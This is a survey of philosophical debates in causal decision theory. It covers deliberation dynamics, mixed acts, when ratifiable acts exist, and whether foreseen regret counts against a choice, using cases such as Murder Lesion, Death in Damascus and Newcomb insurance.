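Full Information covers only free evidence, and deliberation takes time. Suppose Alfred is about to leave and Mary has to act after one round, when shooting is worth 1.71. Armendt thinks she should go by that figure. In his view, causal decision theory evaluates her acts correctly at every moment, whether or not she has reached equilibrium, and doesn't need an added requirement that she reach it before acting. He quotes Skyrms, who thought that an agent who has to act early, and has no special knowledge, is no more likely to make a worse response than a better one, and that her present utilities are in a sense her best estimate of the final ones.

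Arntzenius, by contrast, argues that an ideally rational person would never have wrong beliefs about her own acts, so she must always be in equilibrium. In his view, the step-by-step model only helps us see that an equilibrium exists.

Joyce's position is between these two, and Armendt expects him to agree that an agent can rationally stop early when further thought is burdensome enough. That leaves little practical disagreement. An agent who recognises the kind of problem she is in can predict that she would end in a tie, so Armendt recommends that she "just pick". This saves her from calculating the resting point, which is hard when the payoffs and evidence are uneven. If there are many acts, she may first need to rule out those that would not be in the tie.

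The shortcut can give a different result from deliberation that stops early. After one round of deliberation, Mary should shoot, but if she foresees the tie, she may shoot or not. Armendt accepts this because Mary's beliefs differ in the two cases.

### Getting from a tie to an act

When Mary's confidence that she will shoot settles at 0.32, she still has to act. Khan points out that the agents in Skyrms's and Huttegger's models have only pure acts available, so an agent who stops short of certainty is undecided. Arntzenius instead treats the resting point as a decision. On his view, if Mary acts while 32% confident that she will shoot, she performs the mixed act of shooting with probability 0.32. This is supposed to be the act she can choose without wanting to change her mind.

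Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that this depends on a mistake in calculating what a mixed act is worth. In his example, an animal shelter will send you two brothers, Tom and Tim, and a fair coin decides whether both are cats or both are dogs. Betting $100 at even odds that Tim is a cat would be fair, and so would betting that he is a dog. But a friend proposes that you must bet on "dog" if Tom is a cat and on "cat" if Tom is a dog. You are then certain to lose $100. If a procedure for choosing between two bets is correlated with which bet wins, the value of the procedure is not the average value of the bets.

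The same thing can happen with a predictor. In Plommer's game show, one of two boxes contains $100, and a contestant who opens box A gets an extra $10 whatever is inside. The host put the $100 in the box he foresaw the contestant would not open. Deliberation comes to rest when the contestant is 55% likely to open A, and each box is then worth $55. Arntzenius's method also gives the mixed act a value of $55. But if the host foresees which box the contestant will actually open, the contestant never gets the $100, and the mixed act is worth only 0.55 × $10 = $5.50. Anyone who settles on it would therefore prefer to open either box outright.

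If the host can foresee only the probabilities and not the outcome of the random choice, the 55% mixture is ratifiable, as Arntzenius wanted. Plommer argues that in most of the cases in this debate, the predictor foresees the outcome itself. Death's appointment book, for example, lists the city where the man will be, not the odds he gave himself.

Plommer's method gives a similar result in Murder Lesion. If two-thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion, even when they shoot because of a mixed act, then shooting with probability 9/28 is worth 9/28 × (−16.7), or about −5.4, while both pure acts are worth 0. Joyce would then be wrong that any mixture is permissible. He is right if Mary can use a device whose outcome is independent of the lesion, because a mixture of two acts worth 0 is then also worth 0. The pure acts tie under either assumption, and Plommer tentatively accepts that part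 of Joyce's view.

Plommer is less satisfied with what happens after Mary makes her choice. If she picks shooting and her finger starts to tighten, she should become more confident that she will shoot, and any increase above 9/28 makes refraining better. He sees two ways for her to go through with it. She could keep her equilibrium beliefs until it is too late to stop, but that would mean ignoring her own moving finger. Or she could be resolute and carry out a choice she now thinks is worse, but then she needs a reason to do so. Armendt and Joyce both accept that she will have grounds for regret but deny that this makes shooting irrational. Their answer explains why she is allowed to shoot, but not how someone who always does what looks best could do it.

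*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) describes one way an unstable preference could lead to an act without any decision to randomize. In the example, a screen shows a participant's current choice, and a button switches it. A bell rings when about ten minutes remain, but the participant doesn't know exactly when time will run out and make the choice final. Each time they settle on one option, the other starts to look better, so they keep pressing the button. The share of time they spend on each option ends up matching the equilibrium probabilities, and the outcome is random from their point of view.

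But the timing of the last few presses could depend on a stray thought or an uncomfortable chair. Neal concludes that only a predictor who simulated the participant's thoughts in great detail could forecast the result. If nobody can forecast the choice, the choice isn't evidence about the prediction, and the problem that caused the instability disappears.

### Probabilities for one's own acts

Skyrms's model starts from a deliberating agent's probabilities for her own acts. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi both argued that she can't have such probabilities, at least for the acts she is still choosing among. One reason is that offering her a bet on an act can change whether she does it. We often measure how likely someone thinks an event is by the odds at which they would bet on it. But if someone offers Mary a generous bet that she will shoot, she can win it by shooting, so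 her response would show what the bet had tempted her to do rather than how likely she thought she was to shoot beforehand.

Joyce replies that these probabilities have a different role from ordinary predictions. He says they do forecast behaviour during deliberation, assuming that seeing an act as better than average strengthens the agent's motive for doing it and that she tends to do what she has the strongest motive to do. At equilibrium, they measure the strength of her competing motives once she has taken everything into account. A probability of 0.32 means that Mary is drawn to shooting about half as strongly as to refraining, although she doesn't think either act is better.

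Joyce takes this idea from Aumann's account of games. On that account, when a player's equilibrium strategy is to go left one-third of the time, the one-third is the other player's degree of belief that the first will go left, so nobody needs to roll a die. As Joyce admits, the comparison isn't perfect, because Mary has no opponent whose beliefs could play this part.

People who agree with Spohn and Levi can still use the ratifiability test, because it requires probabilities for the states on the supposition that the agent does a given act, but not a probability for the act itself. But they have to give up the account of how she reaches the resting point.

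Even if Mary can have such probabilities, it isn't obvious how they should affect her other beliefs. The calculation above kept the probability of the lesion fixed at 2/3 given that she shoots and 1/19 given that she refrains. Joyce calls this *free* updating. Under it, Mary has to revise her view of how the lesion affects people like her as she becomes more inclined to shoot. When her probabilities stop changing, she thinks that she would shoot with probability 6/7 if she had the lesion and 1/7 if she didn't, up from 80% and 10% at the start.

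Under *constrained* updating, she keeps the 80% and 10% fixed and lets the other figures change. At the resting point, her probability of having the lesion is still 0.25, because the acts tie at that value, but her probability of shooting is now 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.275.

Joyce links the two methods to different ideas of free will. The free updater thinks the lesion doesn't limit how likely she can make herself to shoot. The constrained updater thinks her inclinations are partly an effect of the lesion, so however strongly she feels drawn to shooting, someone without the lesion still has only a 10% chance of doing it. Joyce leans towards constrained updating in this case but says he has no principled argument against the alternative. Mary faces a tie under both methods, so the choice between them doesn't affect which acts are permissible. It would matter to Arntzenius, who tells her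 to perform the mixed act that matches her final probabilities.

### Stable and unstable equilibria

Mary ends at the same probability of shooting whatever probability she starts with, other than 0 or 1. In other problems, the starting probability matters. The Nice Demon, for example, always foresees the act, and pays 1 for Act 1 and 2 for Act 2. If the agent is *p* likely to choose Act 1, then U(Act 1) = *p* and U(Act 2) = 2 × (1 − *p*), which are equal at *p* = 2/3. An agent who starts exactly there has no reason to change *p*. But one who starts at 0.7 sees Act 1 as better, becomes more likely to choose it, and ends up certain of it. One who starts at 0.6 ends up certain of Act 2.

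An equilibrium is *stable* if an agent who moves slightly away from it has reason to return, and *unstable* if some slight move gives her reason to go further away. The two-thirds point is unstable with the Nice Demon. With the Mean Demon, whose penalties are 50 for Act 1 and 100 for Act 2, the acts also tie at two-thirds, but the equilibrium is stable. An agent who leans further towards Act 1 expects the demon to punish that act, so she leans back.

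Under Joyce's rule, an agent who is certain of an act is in equilibrium, because every alternative has probability 0 and stays there. The equilibrium is stable if the act is better than every alternative on the supposition that she does it, since she would then return to it after a small doubt. If some alternative is better on that supposition, even the smallest doubt about her choice starts moving her away from the act. For Mary, certainty of shooting and certainty of refraining are both unstable equilibria.

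Neal sorts equilibria this way for a variant of Newcomb's problem that the philosopher Arif Ahmed calls Newcomb insurance. The prize in the opaque box is $100 instead of $1,000,000. After choosing, but before opening the box, the participant must bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. In Ahmed's version the transparent box is empty, but Neal also considers versions where it holds money.

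Neal supposes that the predictor works by simulating the participant's thoughts almost perfectly. The participant therefore can't tell whether they are the real person or the simulation, gives each a probability of one-half, and wants the real person to do well either way. What they are uncertain about is the plan that their other self will follow. As they lean towards a plan, they expect their other self to lean the same way. With $40 in the transparent box, Neal's formulas give five equilibria:

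| Probability of each plan | Expected payoff | Stable? |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet right: 100% | $125 | Yes |
| One box, bet wrong: 100% | $75 | No |
| Two boxes, bet wrong: 100% | $15 | No |
| One box, bet wrong: 65%; two boxes, bet wrong: 35% | $99.50 | Yes |
| One box, bet right: 20%; one box, bet wrong: 55%; two boxes, bet wrong: 25% | $97.50 | No |

A participant who starts close to the 65–35 mixture will stay near it, even though another equilibrium pays $125. Neal, following a suggestion by Arntzenius, recommends the stable equilibrium with the higher payoff. That advice comes from comparing the equilibria from outside the deliberation, since a participant who only moves towards what currently looks better cannot get from the mixture to the $125.

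The update rule matters as well as the starting point. Suppose the man in Damascus thinks the book is 90% accurate and that he is 62.5% likely to stay. By Joyce's rule, his probability of staying falls to 0.526 after one round and 0.505 after two, so he settles quickly. If he instead became certain of whichever city currently looked better, he would switch back and forth forever. Armendt notes that an agent who seeks the good continuously always reaches equilibrium in this problem, while one who moves in separate steps may overshoot and is sure to settle only under further conditions, such as taking smaller steps over time. For problems with more than two acts, he cites Greg Lauro and Simon Huttegger's warning that some rules may have no stable equilibrium.

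Lauro and Huttegger also applied the idea of *structural stability* to these models. A model is structurally stable if its general pattern of resting points survives a small change in the problem or the rule, whereas ordinary stability concerns a small change in the agent's beliefs. Mary's problem is structurally stable under changes in the payoffs. If a miss lowers her payoff by 29 instead of 30, the resting point moves only from a 0.321 to a 0.332 probability of shooting, and it remains stable.

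Newcomb insurance does not meet this condition when the transparent box is empty. The two mixed equilibria in Neal's table then merge into a single unstable one, in which the agent takes one box with 75% probability and two boxes with 25% probability, and bets against the predictor in both cases. If the transparent box contains even one dollar, the two equilibria are separate and one of them is stable.

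## When a ratifiable act exists

Death in Damascus, Murder Lesion and the Mean Demon all lack a ratifiable pure act. A mixed act is sometimes ratifiable when no pure act is. In Death in Damascus, for example, tossing a coin to decide is ratifiable if Death can't foresee how it will land. Skyrms called the general question of existence delicate and left it open. Halpern (2018), in *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts*, proved that a ratifiable act always exists under two assumptions about randomising. If either assumption fails, there may be no ratifiable act.

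### How a mixed act helps

In Halpern's example, an agent must take either a red box or a blue box. An extremely accurate predictor has put $1,000 in the box he expects her to leave. As in Death in Damascus, neither pure act is ratifiable.

Now give her a device that picks red with probability *p* and blue otherwise. Suppose that the predictor is never wrong about a pure choice, and that if she uses the device, she thinks it *p* likely that he expected red. The money is then in the blue box with probability *p*, so

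U(red given the mix) = 1,000 × (1 − *p*)

U(blue given the mix) = 1,000 × *p*

U(the mix given the mix) = 2,000 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

If *p* is 0.6, red is worth $400, blue $600 and the device $480, so she would rather take blue. If *p* is one-half, all three are worth $500, and the half-half mix is the only ratifiable act.

Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, argued that we should expect this. He treats Death in Damascus as a zero-sum game, in which Death gains whatever the man loses. Solutions to such games often require mixed strategies, and nobody counts that against game theory. If the man's deliberation settles on a probability of one-half for each city and something then forces him to act, Harper thinks the man himself serves as the chance device, so he may not need a coin.

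A mixed act can also yield a higher payoff than the pure act it replaces. Harper uses an example that the philosopher Reed Richter offered as an objection to causal decision theory. Two partners each choose an act without communicating, and both receive the payoff shown.

| | Partner does Act 1 | Partner does Act 2 |
|---|---|---|
| You do Act 1 | 10 | 100 |
| You do Act 2 | 100 | −1,000 |

You expect your partner to do whatever you do. Richter thought you should do Act 1, to avoid the −1,000. But Act 1 isn't ratifiable, because if you suppose that you do it, you expect your partner to do it too, and Act 2 would then yield 100 while Act 1 yields only 10.

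Harper assumes that your partner will also copy a mixed act, using a separate device. If you both do Act 1 with probability *p*, Act 1 is worth 100 − 90*p* and Act 2 is worth 1,100*p* − 1,000. These are equal when *p* is about 0.9244. Both acts and the mix are then worth about 16.8, which is better than the 10 you would get if you both did Act 1. The devices must be separate, because the mix would be worth about −66 if a single spin settled both choices.

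### A theorem and its two assumptions

Halpern considers problems with finitely many acts, states and outcomes. Let A₁ to Aₙ be the pure acts, and let M be the mixed act of doing A₁ with probability α₁, A₂ with probability α₂, and so on.

His assumption of *free randomising* is that, in each state, a mixed act gives the matching mix of the pure acts' outcomes and nothing else. In terms of utility,

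*u*(M, K) = α₁ × *u*(A₁, K) + … + αₙ × *u*(Aₙ, K)

The other assumption, which we can call *matching evidence*, is that supposing a mixed act gives the matching mix of the conditional probabilities:

P(K given M) = α₁ × P(K given A₁) + … + αₙ × P(K given Aₙ)

The calculation for the two boxes used both. If both hold, at least one act, pure or mixed, is ratifiable.

The proof closely follows the usual proof that games have a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. It relies on a theorem Shizuo Kakutani published in 1941 about maps that send each point *x* of a space to a set *f*(*x*) of points in the same space. A *fixed point* is a point *x* that belongs to *f*(*x*). Kakutani showed that a fixed point exists if the space is a non-empty, convex and compact subset of *n*-dimensional Euclidean space, each set *f*(*x*) is non-empty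 and convex, and *f* has a closed graph.

Halpern applies Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to the set of all acts, pure and mixed. He defines *f*(M) as the set of acts that look best if the agent supposes that she does M. An act M is ratifiable exactly when it belongs to *f*(M), so to prove that a ratifiable act exists, he only has to check the theorem's conditions.

Each act corresponds to a list of *n* probabilities that add up to 1. With two pure acts, these lists form a line segment, and with three they form a triangle. The space is non-empty because it contains the pure acts. It is convex because a mix of two mixed acts is another mixed act, so the space contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. It is compact because it is bounded and includes its edges.

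To check the conditions on *f*, let N be a second act, with probabilities β₁ to βₙ. The two assumptions together give

U(N given M) = Σ αᵢ × βⱼ × U(Aⱼ given Aᵢ)

where the sum runs over every pair of pure acts. This value changes continuously as the probabilities in M and N change. A continuous function on a compact space has a maximum, so for every M there is at least one best act, and *f*(M) is non-empty. If two acts tie for best, any mix of them has the same value, so *f*(M) is convex.

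A closed graph means that best responses stay best in the limit. Suppose that the acts M₁, M₂, … approach M, and that N₁, N₂, … are best responses to them and approach N. If N were not a best response to M, some act would beat it by a positive margin. By continuity, that act would also beat Nₖ as a response to Mₖ for large enough k, which contradicts Nₖ being a best response. All of Kakutani's conditions therefore hold, so some act is a best response to itself.

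The two boxes show why *f* has to produce sets. The best response is to take red for certain when *p* is below one-half and blue for certain when *p* is above it. If *f* gave only one act at each point, it could jump from red to blue without ever matching *p*. But at one-half all the acts tie, so the set there includes the half-half mix, which matches *p*.

The proof uses matching evidence only to establish continuity. The theorem would still hold if the predictor exaggerated the agent's leanings, as long as a small change in her odds only slightly changed what she expected the predictor to have done. The same method gives a corresponding theorem for the policies of learning agents.

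There may also be no ratifiable choice when the options are infinite. If someone can name any whole number and receive that many dollars, no choice is ratifiable, because a higher number is always better. *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem* (Glicksberg, 1952) extended Kakutani's result to more general spaces, and so to games with a continuous range of strategies and continuous payoffs.

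In a footnote, Halpern says the same arguments show that Skyrms's deliberation process converges. But Kakutani's theorem shows only that a resting point exists, not that every way of deliberating reaches one.

### When randomising has a price

The theorem assumes that randomising is free, but the acts themselves can have costs. If it takes $1 of effort to reach the red box and $3 to reach the blue one, a half-half mix costs $2 on average, and the theorem still applies. It can fail when there is a charge for randomising itself.

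Suppose the agent must pay one cent to use the device. For any *p*, if the agent has chosen the mix, one of the boxes is worth at least $500, while the mix is worth at most $499.99. So no mixed act is ratifiable, and neither pure act was ratifiable even before the fee.

Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, found the same problem in rock-paper-scissors. The game's only equilibrium normally has both players choosing each move one-third of the time. Halpern and Pass add a deduction for complexity, subtracting 1 from a player's payoff for a fixed move and 2 for any strategy that randomises. Whatever one player does, the other has a fixed move that earns at least as much as any mix before the deduction, and its deduction is smaller. So neither player can be randomising in equilibrium. But if both play fixed moves, at least one of them can do better by switching to another fixed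 move. The game therefore has no equilibrium, however small the extra deduction for randomising.

A tiny charge causes only a tiny failure. If the charge is one cent, the agent who randomises half and half would gain only one cent by taking a box outright. Halpern and Pass point out that players may not bother to change strategy for a small gain, and that staying put can be a true equilibrium if changing carries its own penalty. This helps less in their example, where the extra charge is as large as the prize for winning a round.

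### When randomising is evidence

Halpern breaks the assumption of matching evidence by changing the predictor's policy. If the predictor expects a pure choice, he puts the $1,000 in the other box, as before. If he expects the agent to randomise, whatever the odds, he puts it in the red box. Using the randomising device costs nothing, and the predictor can't foresee which box it will pick.

| Act supposed | Where the money is | Value of the act | Better alternative |
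|---|---|---|---|
| Red for certain | Blue box | $0 | Blue, $1,000 |
| Blue for certain | Red box | $0 | Red, $1,000 |
| Red with probability *p*, between 0 and 1 | Red box | $1,000 × *p* | Red, $1,000 |

These are all the possible acts, and none is ratifiable. Under matching evidence, a half-half mix would make the red box 50% likely to hold the money, but here it makes the red box certain to hold it. The probability jumps as soon as the agent moves from a pure act to a mixed one, so it lacks the continuity that the proof requires.

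The evidential rule also has trouble here, because no act is best. Picking red with probability 0.99 has an evidential expected value of $990, and picking it with probability 0.999 has a value of $999. Every mixed act is worse than some other, but picking red for certain is worth nothing. In practice, the agent can get as close to $1,000 as her device allows.

In another case, the evidential rule gives a clear answer, but no act is ratifiable. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, describe a predictor who poisons a bottle of wine if he foresees any chance that the agent will drink it. Good wine is worth 1, poisoned wine −100 and abstaining 0. The agent's best policy is never to drink, but it isn't ratifiable, because if she is certain to abstain, the wine is safe and she would do better to drink it. Any policy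 that gives her some chance of drinking isn't ratifiable either, because the wine is then poisoned and she would do better to abstain.

Matching evidence isn't always necessary, and Harper allows that it can fail. In one version of Death in Damascus, meeting Death is worth −100, avoiding him is worth 0, and staying in Damascus adds 5 because the man can visit his mother. Under matching evidence, with a perfect predictor, the ratifiable mix is to stay with probability 0.525. Harper instead supposes that Death sees the man's odds and picks the city that is worse for him, so Death's choice flips when the man's probability of staying passes one-half. A half-half mix is then best, and it is ratifiable if, at exactly one-half, the man thinks Death is 52.5% likely to come to Damascus. Both mixes are worth −47.5.

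### When Death foresees how indecision ends

Harper also assumes that Death can't predict how the man's chance device will turn out. Wolfgang Schwarz drops this assumption in *Decision problems without equilibria*. He treats indecision as a state of mind that leads to one act or another by chance. In his variant, Death correctly predicts 60% of straight decisions but always foresees which act indecision will lead to.

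Let survival be worth 1 and death 0. If the man decides outright on either city, he has a 0.4 chance of survival, but he will think the other city would have given him 0.6. If he stays evenly undecided, he is certain to die, because Death will be waiting wherever he ends up. But he doesn't know where that is, so going straight to either city seems to offer a 0.5 chance. Leaning more towards one city doesn't help, because indecision is still worth 0 and the other city then seems to offer a better than 0.5 chance. So no decision is ratifiable and no state of indecision is stable.

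This case does not allow free randomising. If the appointment book named Damascus, a man tossing an ordinary coin would still have a one-half chance of going to Aleppo and surviving. Here, the book names Damascus only if the man's indecision will take him there, so he has no chance of surviving when it does.

One might reply that the man's indecision is only a state of belief about his future act, not something he does. Schwarz answers with a case in which Death's sister kills anyone who ends deliberation unsure of what he will do. The man should surely choose a city before that happens, yet neither city is ratifiable.

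A reader of Schwarz's post objected that fixed-point theorems apply however we list the options. If indecision is a third option that means certain death, an equilibrium still exists, giving indecision probability zero and each city one-half. But a man in that equilibrium is undecided, so the theory would both require and forbid indecision. The reader concluded that indecision shouldn't count as an option. Schwarz agreed, but replied that any theory that recommends indecision as a solution must take its disadvantages into account.

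### What to do when nothing is ratifiable

Harper thinks that committing to an unratifiable act gives an agent evidence that the commitment is irrational. His rule is to choose the ratifiable act with the highest causal expected utility. He calls cases with no ratifiable act "genuinely pathological" and is content for causal decision theory to recommend nothing in them.

He must then accept that a one-cent fee on a coin toss can leave an agent with no advice, even when the options differ a great deal. Against the Mean Demon, his rule doesn't favour Act 1 when the agent can't randomise, even though Act 1's penalty is only half as large.

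In *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, Weirich (1986) objects that some choices in such cases are plainly rational, and proposes a rule for identifying them. Act B *opposes* act A if B looks better than A on the supposition that the agent does A, and no chain of switches leads from B back to A. Each switch in a chain is to an act that looks at least as good as the current one, on the supposition that the agent does the current one. The agent discards every opposed act, then picks the remaining act with the best result on the supposition that she does it.

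In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes opposes taking one, so the agent takes both. Against the Mean Demon, each act looks better if the agent supposes she will perform the other, so neither opposes the other and the agent chooses Act 1. Weirich proves that when the number of acts is finite, at least one has no opponent. If an agent moves from an act to its opponent, then to that act's opponent, and so on, she can never return to an earlier act, so she must eventually reach one that has no opponent.

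The rule sometimes recommends an act that the agent will think inferior as soon as she chooses it. It also gives no answer in Halpern's red-box case, which has infinitely many mixed acts and no best one.

Schwarz considers several responses without settling on one. Someone who keeps ratifiability as a strict requirement can say that every option is forbidden and the agent faces a rational dilemma. But then a reasonable person can be unable to avoid acting irrationally just because someone is predicting their choices. An option with a 40% chance of survival is also as forbidden as one that means certain death. One could instead say that what is permitted is indeterminate, but that gives no more guidance. Schwarz wants decision theory to work as instructions for building an ideal agent, and such instructions need to cover these cases.

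He is tempted to say that the man should go straight to either city and take the 40% chance. But it is hard to allow this without also allowing unratifiable acts in other cases. In another case of his, a traveller chooses between Aleppo, Damascus and Homs. If the god Dionysos foresees Aleppo or Damascus, he meets the traveller there, which is mildly unpleasant and worth −1. If Dionysos foresees Homs, he fills the other two cities with lethal gas, and the traveller is tortured in Homs, which is worth −20, while going to either of the other cities would be worth −25. Going to Homs is the only ratifiable act, yet the reasoning that allowed the man to go straight to a city in the Death case also seems to allow the traveller to go to Aleppo or Damascus.

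Halpern doesn't think a utility penalty for randomising is pathological, because randomising takes mental effort. He and Pass note that people hold rock-paper-scissors championships and write books on strategy. Champions can't be choosing each move one-third of the time, since that would give them no advantage over their opponents. Halpern doesn't believe that rational acts must always be ratifiable, and he agrees with Joyce that the agent should do what causal decision theory recommends, even if she then regrets it. Skyrms similarly says that an agent who foresees that no act will be ratifiable may as well choose the one with the highest current expected utility.

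Jeffrey suspected that an agent without a ratifiable option must have something wrong with their beliefs or preferences. Rabinowicz (1985), in *Om ratifikationismen*, finds this puzzling, since an agent can reach such a position through reasonable beliefs. He also argues against requiring an agent to choose a ratifiable act when one exists. In his example, two travellers, X and Y, want to meet but can't communicate. Each can go left, straight on or right. They will meet if both go straight on, or if one goes left and the other right. The straight road has a heavy toll, and the left road is more comfortable than the right. X's payoffs are as follows, and Y's are analogous.

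| | Y goes left | Y goes straight on | Y goes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| X goes left | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| X goes straight on | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| X goes right | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The travellers think alike and have usually both gone left in the past. Suppose X thinks Y is 70% likely to go left, but would become 90% sure that Y goes the same way as him, whichever way he decided to go. By his current beliefs, going right is worth 0.7, going left at most 0.4, and going straight on less than zero. But if he supposes that he goes right, he expects Y to go right too, and left looks better. If he supposes that he goes left, right looks better for the same reason. Only going straight on is ratifiable.

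If they could randomise freely and were sure to use the same odds, going left with probability 0.55 and right with probability 0.45 would also be ratifiable. That mix would be worth 0.55, slightly more than the 0.5 from both going straight on. Rabinowicz rules out this mix by supposing that they would face a severe penalty for tossing coins, or that their religion forbids it.

Rabinowicz thinks X should go right. An obvious objection is that Y, reasoning in the same way, will also go right, so they will miss each other. He replies that following the ratifiability requirement can also leave everyone worse off, as it does when both prisoners confess in the prisoner's dilemma.

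Rabinowicz then argues that if X decided to go right, X would be justified in thinking that Y was going right too. But X now thinks that Y is going left, and knows that his decision can't affect which way Y goes, so he expects that later belief to be justified but false. Rabinowicz asks why X should choose on the basis of a belief that X now thinks is false. To accept this argument, X must be willing to go right even though he knows that, once he has decided, he will think the left road is better.

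## Is expected regret a reason against a choice?

Many philosophers think that a choice is irrational if the agent knows in advance, as Rabinowicz's traveller does, that another option will look better once the choice is made. Their argument runs as follows:

1. An agent who chooses an unratifiable act will then prefer some alternative, and will be better informed than she was before she chose.
2. A rational agent doesn't choose an act if she knows that, once better informed, she will prefer an alternative.
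3. So a rational agent doesn't knowingly choose an unratifiable act.

The conclusion is the *maxim of ratifiability*, that one should choose only ratifiable acts. Harper, Weirich and Sobel each defended a version of it. If an agent chooses an unratifiable act and notices what she has chosen, it follows from the definition of ratifiability that she will prefer an alternative. The dispute is over whether a rational agent must avoid regret she can foresee.

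The maxim doesn't determine which act to choose when several are ratifiable. *Back to ratificationism?* describes two ways to complete it. The agent can pick the ratifiable act with the highest U given her present beliefs, or the one with the highest U when each is evaluated on the supposition that she chooses it. Against the Nice Demon, an agent who is 90% sure that she will choose Act 1 would choose Act 1 under the first rule (0.9 against 0.2) and Act 2 under the second (2 against 1).

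Weirich thought full ratifiability too strict, and asked only that the act have no opponent. *Stable and Retrievable Options* argues that this weaker demand conflicts with dominance. Here is a case of the conflict, in which a perfect predictor has foreseen the act:

| | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do A | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Do B | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| Do C | 0 | 5 | 0 |

If the agent supposes that she does A, B looks better. If she supposes B, C looks better, and if she supposes C, A looks better than C. Every switch away from an act can therefore lead back to it, so no act has an opponent. Weirich's rule then picks A, which yields 10 when the predictor foresees it, even though B yields 1 more than A in every column. *Stable and Retrievable Options* proposes an intermediate condition, "moderate" stability, to avoid this problem.

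### Two ideas about future preferences

In 2008, Arntzenius defended *Piaf's maxim*, the principle that a rational person can't foresee regretting her own decisions. He named it after Edith Piaf, who sang "Non, je ne regrette rien". He also proposed a more exact principle, *Desire Reflection*, which requires an agent's present estimate of an act's value to equal the average of the estimates she may have later, weighted by how likely she is to have each one. He relied only on a weak version of Desire Reflection, which covers changes in her estimate that come purely from new evidence.

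To support the weak version, he imagined a friend who shares your values and starting beliefs but has learned something you haven't. The friend can't tell you what it is, but can advise you. You should surely take the advice. Your later self is in the friend's position, because it knows more than you do now.

The evidential rule violates this principle in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the player will see into the opaque box before making a final choice. Whatever the box contains, taking both boxes will then have a V $1,000 higher than taking one. The player knows this in advance, yet before looking, V is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both.

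The causal rule satisfies Desire Reflection, because U depends on the agent's probabilities for the states, and she can't expect new evidence to raise or lower those probabilities on average. In Joyce's version of Murder Lesion, Mary at first values shooting at 2. She thinks it 24% likely that she will shoot, which would lower the value of shooting to about −16.7, and 76% likely that she will refrain, which would raise it to about 7.9. The weighted average is 2, the same as her initial value.

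But she will regret her choice either way, so she still violates Piaf's maxim. Plommer therefore warns against conflating the two principles. Desire Reflection concerns the average over everything Mary might learn about her choice, while Piaf's maxim concerns only the case where she has chosen the act in question.

The comparison with a friend is also less persuasive here. A friend who knew whether Mary was going to shoot or refrain would advise her to do the opposite. If she took that advice, what the friend knew about her would no longer be true.

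### When regret is warranted

Joyce (2012) distinguishes two "no regrets" principles. The stronger one forbids any choice that the agent knows she will regret. Joyce rejects it in favour of a weaker one, on which a foreseen regret counts against an act only to the extent that it is likely to be warranted, meaning that the alternative really would have turned out better. For example, Mary can be certain that she will regret shooting without being certain that shooting is a mistake.

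At her resting point, Mary thinks it 25% likely that she has the lesion. If she shoots, her regret will be warranted only if she has it and misses, so its chance of being warranted is 25%. If she refrains, her regret will be warranted if she would have hit Alfred, and the chance of that is 75%. A mistaken shot costs her 30, however, while a mistaken failure to shoot costs her only 10. The expected cost of a mistake is therefore the same for both acts:

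Shooting: 0.25 × 30 = 7.5

Refraining: 0.75 × 10 = 7.5

These numbers are already part of the causal calculation, in which U(shoot) = 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 30 = 0. If Mary ruled out shooting because she would regret it, she would be counting the danger of a miss twice. This double counting is Joyce's main objection to the maxim of ratifiability, and the objection doesn't depend on Mary's numbers. In any choice between two acts, the difference in U equals the difference between the expected losses from choosing wrongly, so an agent who compares the utilities has already taken warranted regret into account.

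Rabinowicz had reached a similar conclusion about stability by a different argument. In 1985, he thought that an option's instability was a reason against it, though one that other reasons could outweigh. In *Ratifiability and stability* (1988), he withdrew this claim and held that stability gives an agent no reason for or against any option. On the earlier view, but not the later one, the traveller has some reason to go straight on along the toll road, because that is his only ratifiable act.

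Defenders of the maxim can answer the charge of double counting by disputing the 25%, which is Mary's probability before she chooses. She already knows that once she has decided to shoot, she will think it about 67% likely that she has the lesion.

Joyce considers an extreme version in which the lesion is 99.9% likely if Mary shoots and 0.1% likely if she refrains. The two acts still tie when she thinks the lesion is 25% likely, which happens when she is about 25% likely to shoot. Joyce's view still permits her to shoot, even though 999 of every 1,000 people like her who shoot miss.

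| Regret about | Chance that it is warranted, before choosing | After choosing, original case | After choosing, extreme case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting | 25% | 66.7% | 99.9% |
| Refraining | 75% | 94.7% | 99.9% |

Egan's intuition that shooting is plainly wrong is strongest here. Before Mary chooses, the expected loss from a mistake is 7.5 for either option. Under the probabilities she will have after choosing, it is about 30 if she shoots and 10 if she refrains.

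A causal decision theorist has a principled reason to use the earlier probabilities. Choosing to shoot doesn't give Mary the lesion, and the jump from 25% to 99.9% reflects only what her choice would reveal. Full Information, Joyce's requirement that she use all the free evidence, doesn't cover this evidence, because she can't get it before she chooses. Joyce's reply is therefore consistent, but it won't persuade someone who thinks Mary should care about what her choice would reveal, because the double-counting argument assumes that the earlier probabilities are the right ones.

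### Whether to trust the intuition about shooting

Some philosophers doubt that Egan's intuition is about the problem that causal decision theory evaluates. *On an alleged counter-example to causal decision theory* argues that Egan and the theory evaluate the act under different descriptions of the situation, and that these descriptions are inconsistent with each other.

Schwarz raises a related worry about Egan's Psychopath Button. Pressing the button would kill all psychopaths. The agent would like that, but not if it meant dying herself. She is confident that she isn't a psychopath, but believes that only a psychopath would press. If pressing were rational and she knew that she was rational, she would know that she was going to press, so she couldn't be confident that she wasn't a psychopath. She therefore seems to need to think she is irrational to be in the situation at all.

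This counts against treating her first estimate as the verdict of causal decision theory. Mary is still a difficulty in the extreme case, since her beliefs at the resting point are consistent with her being rational and the theory still permits her to shoot.

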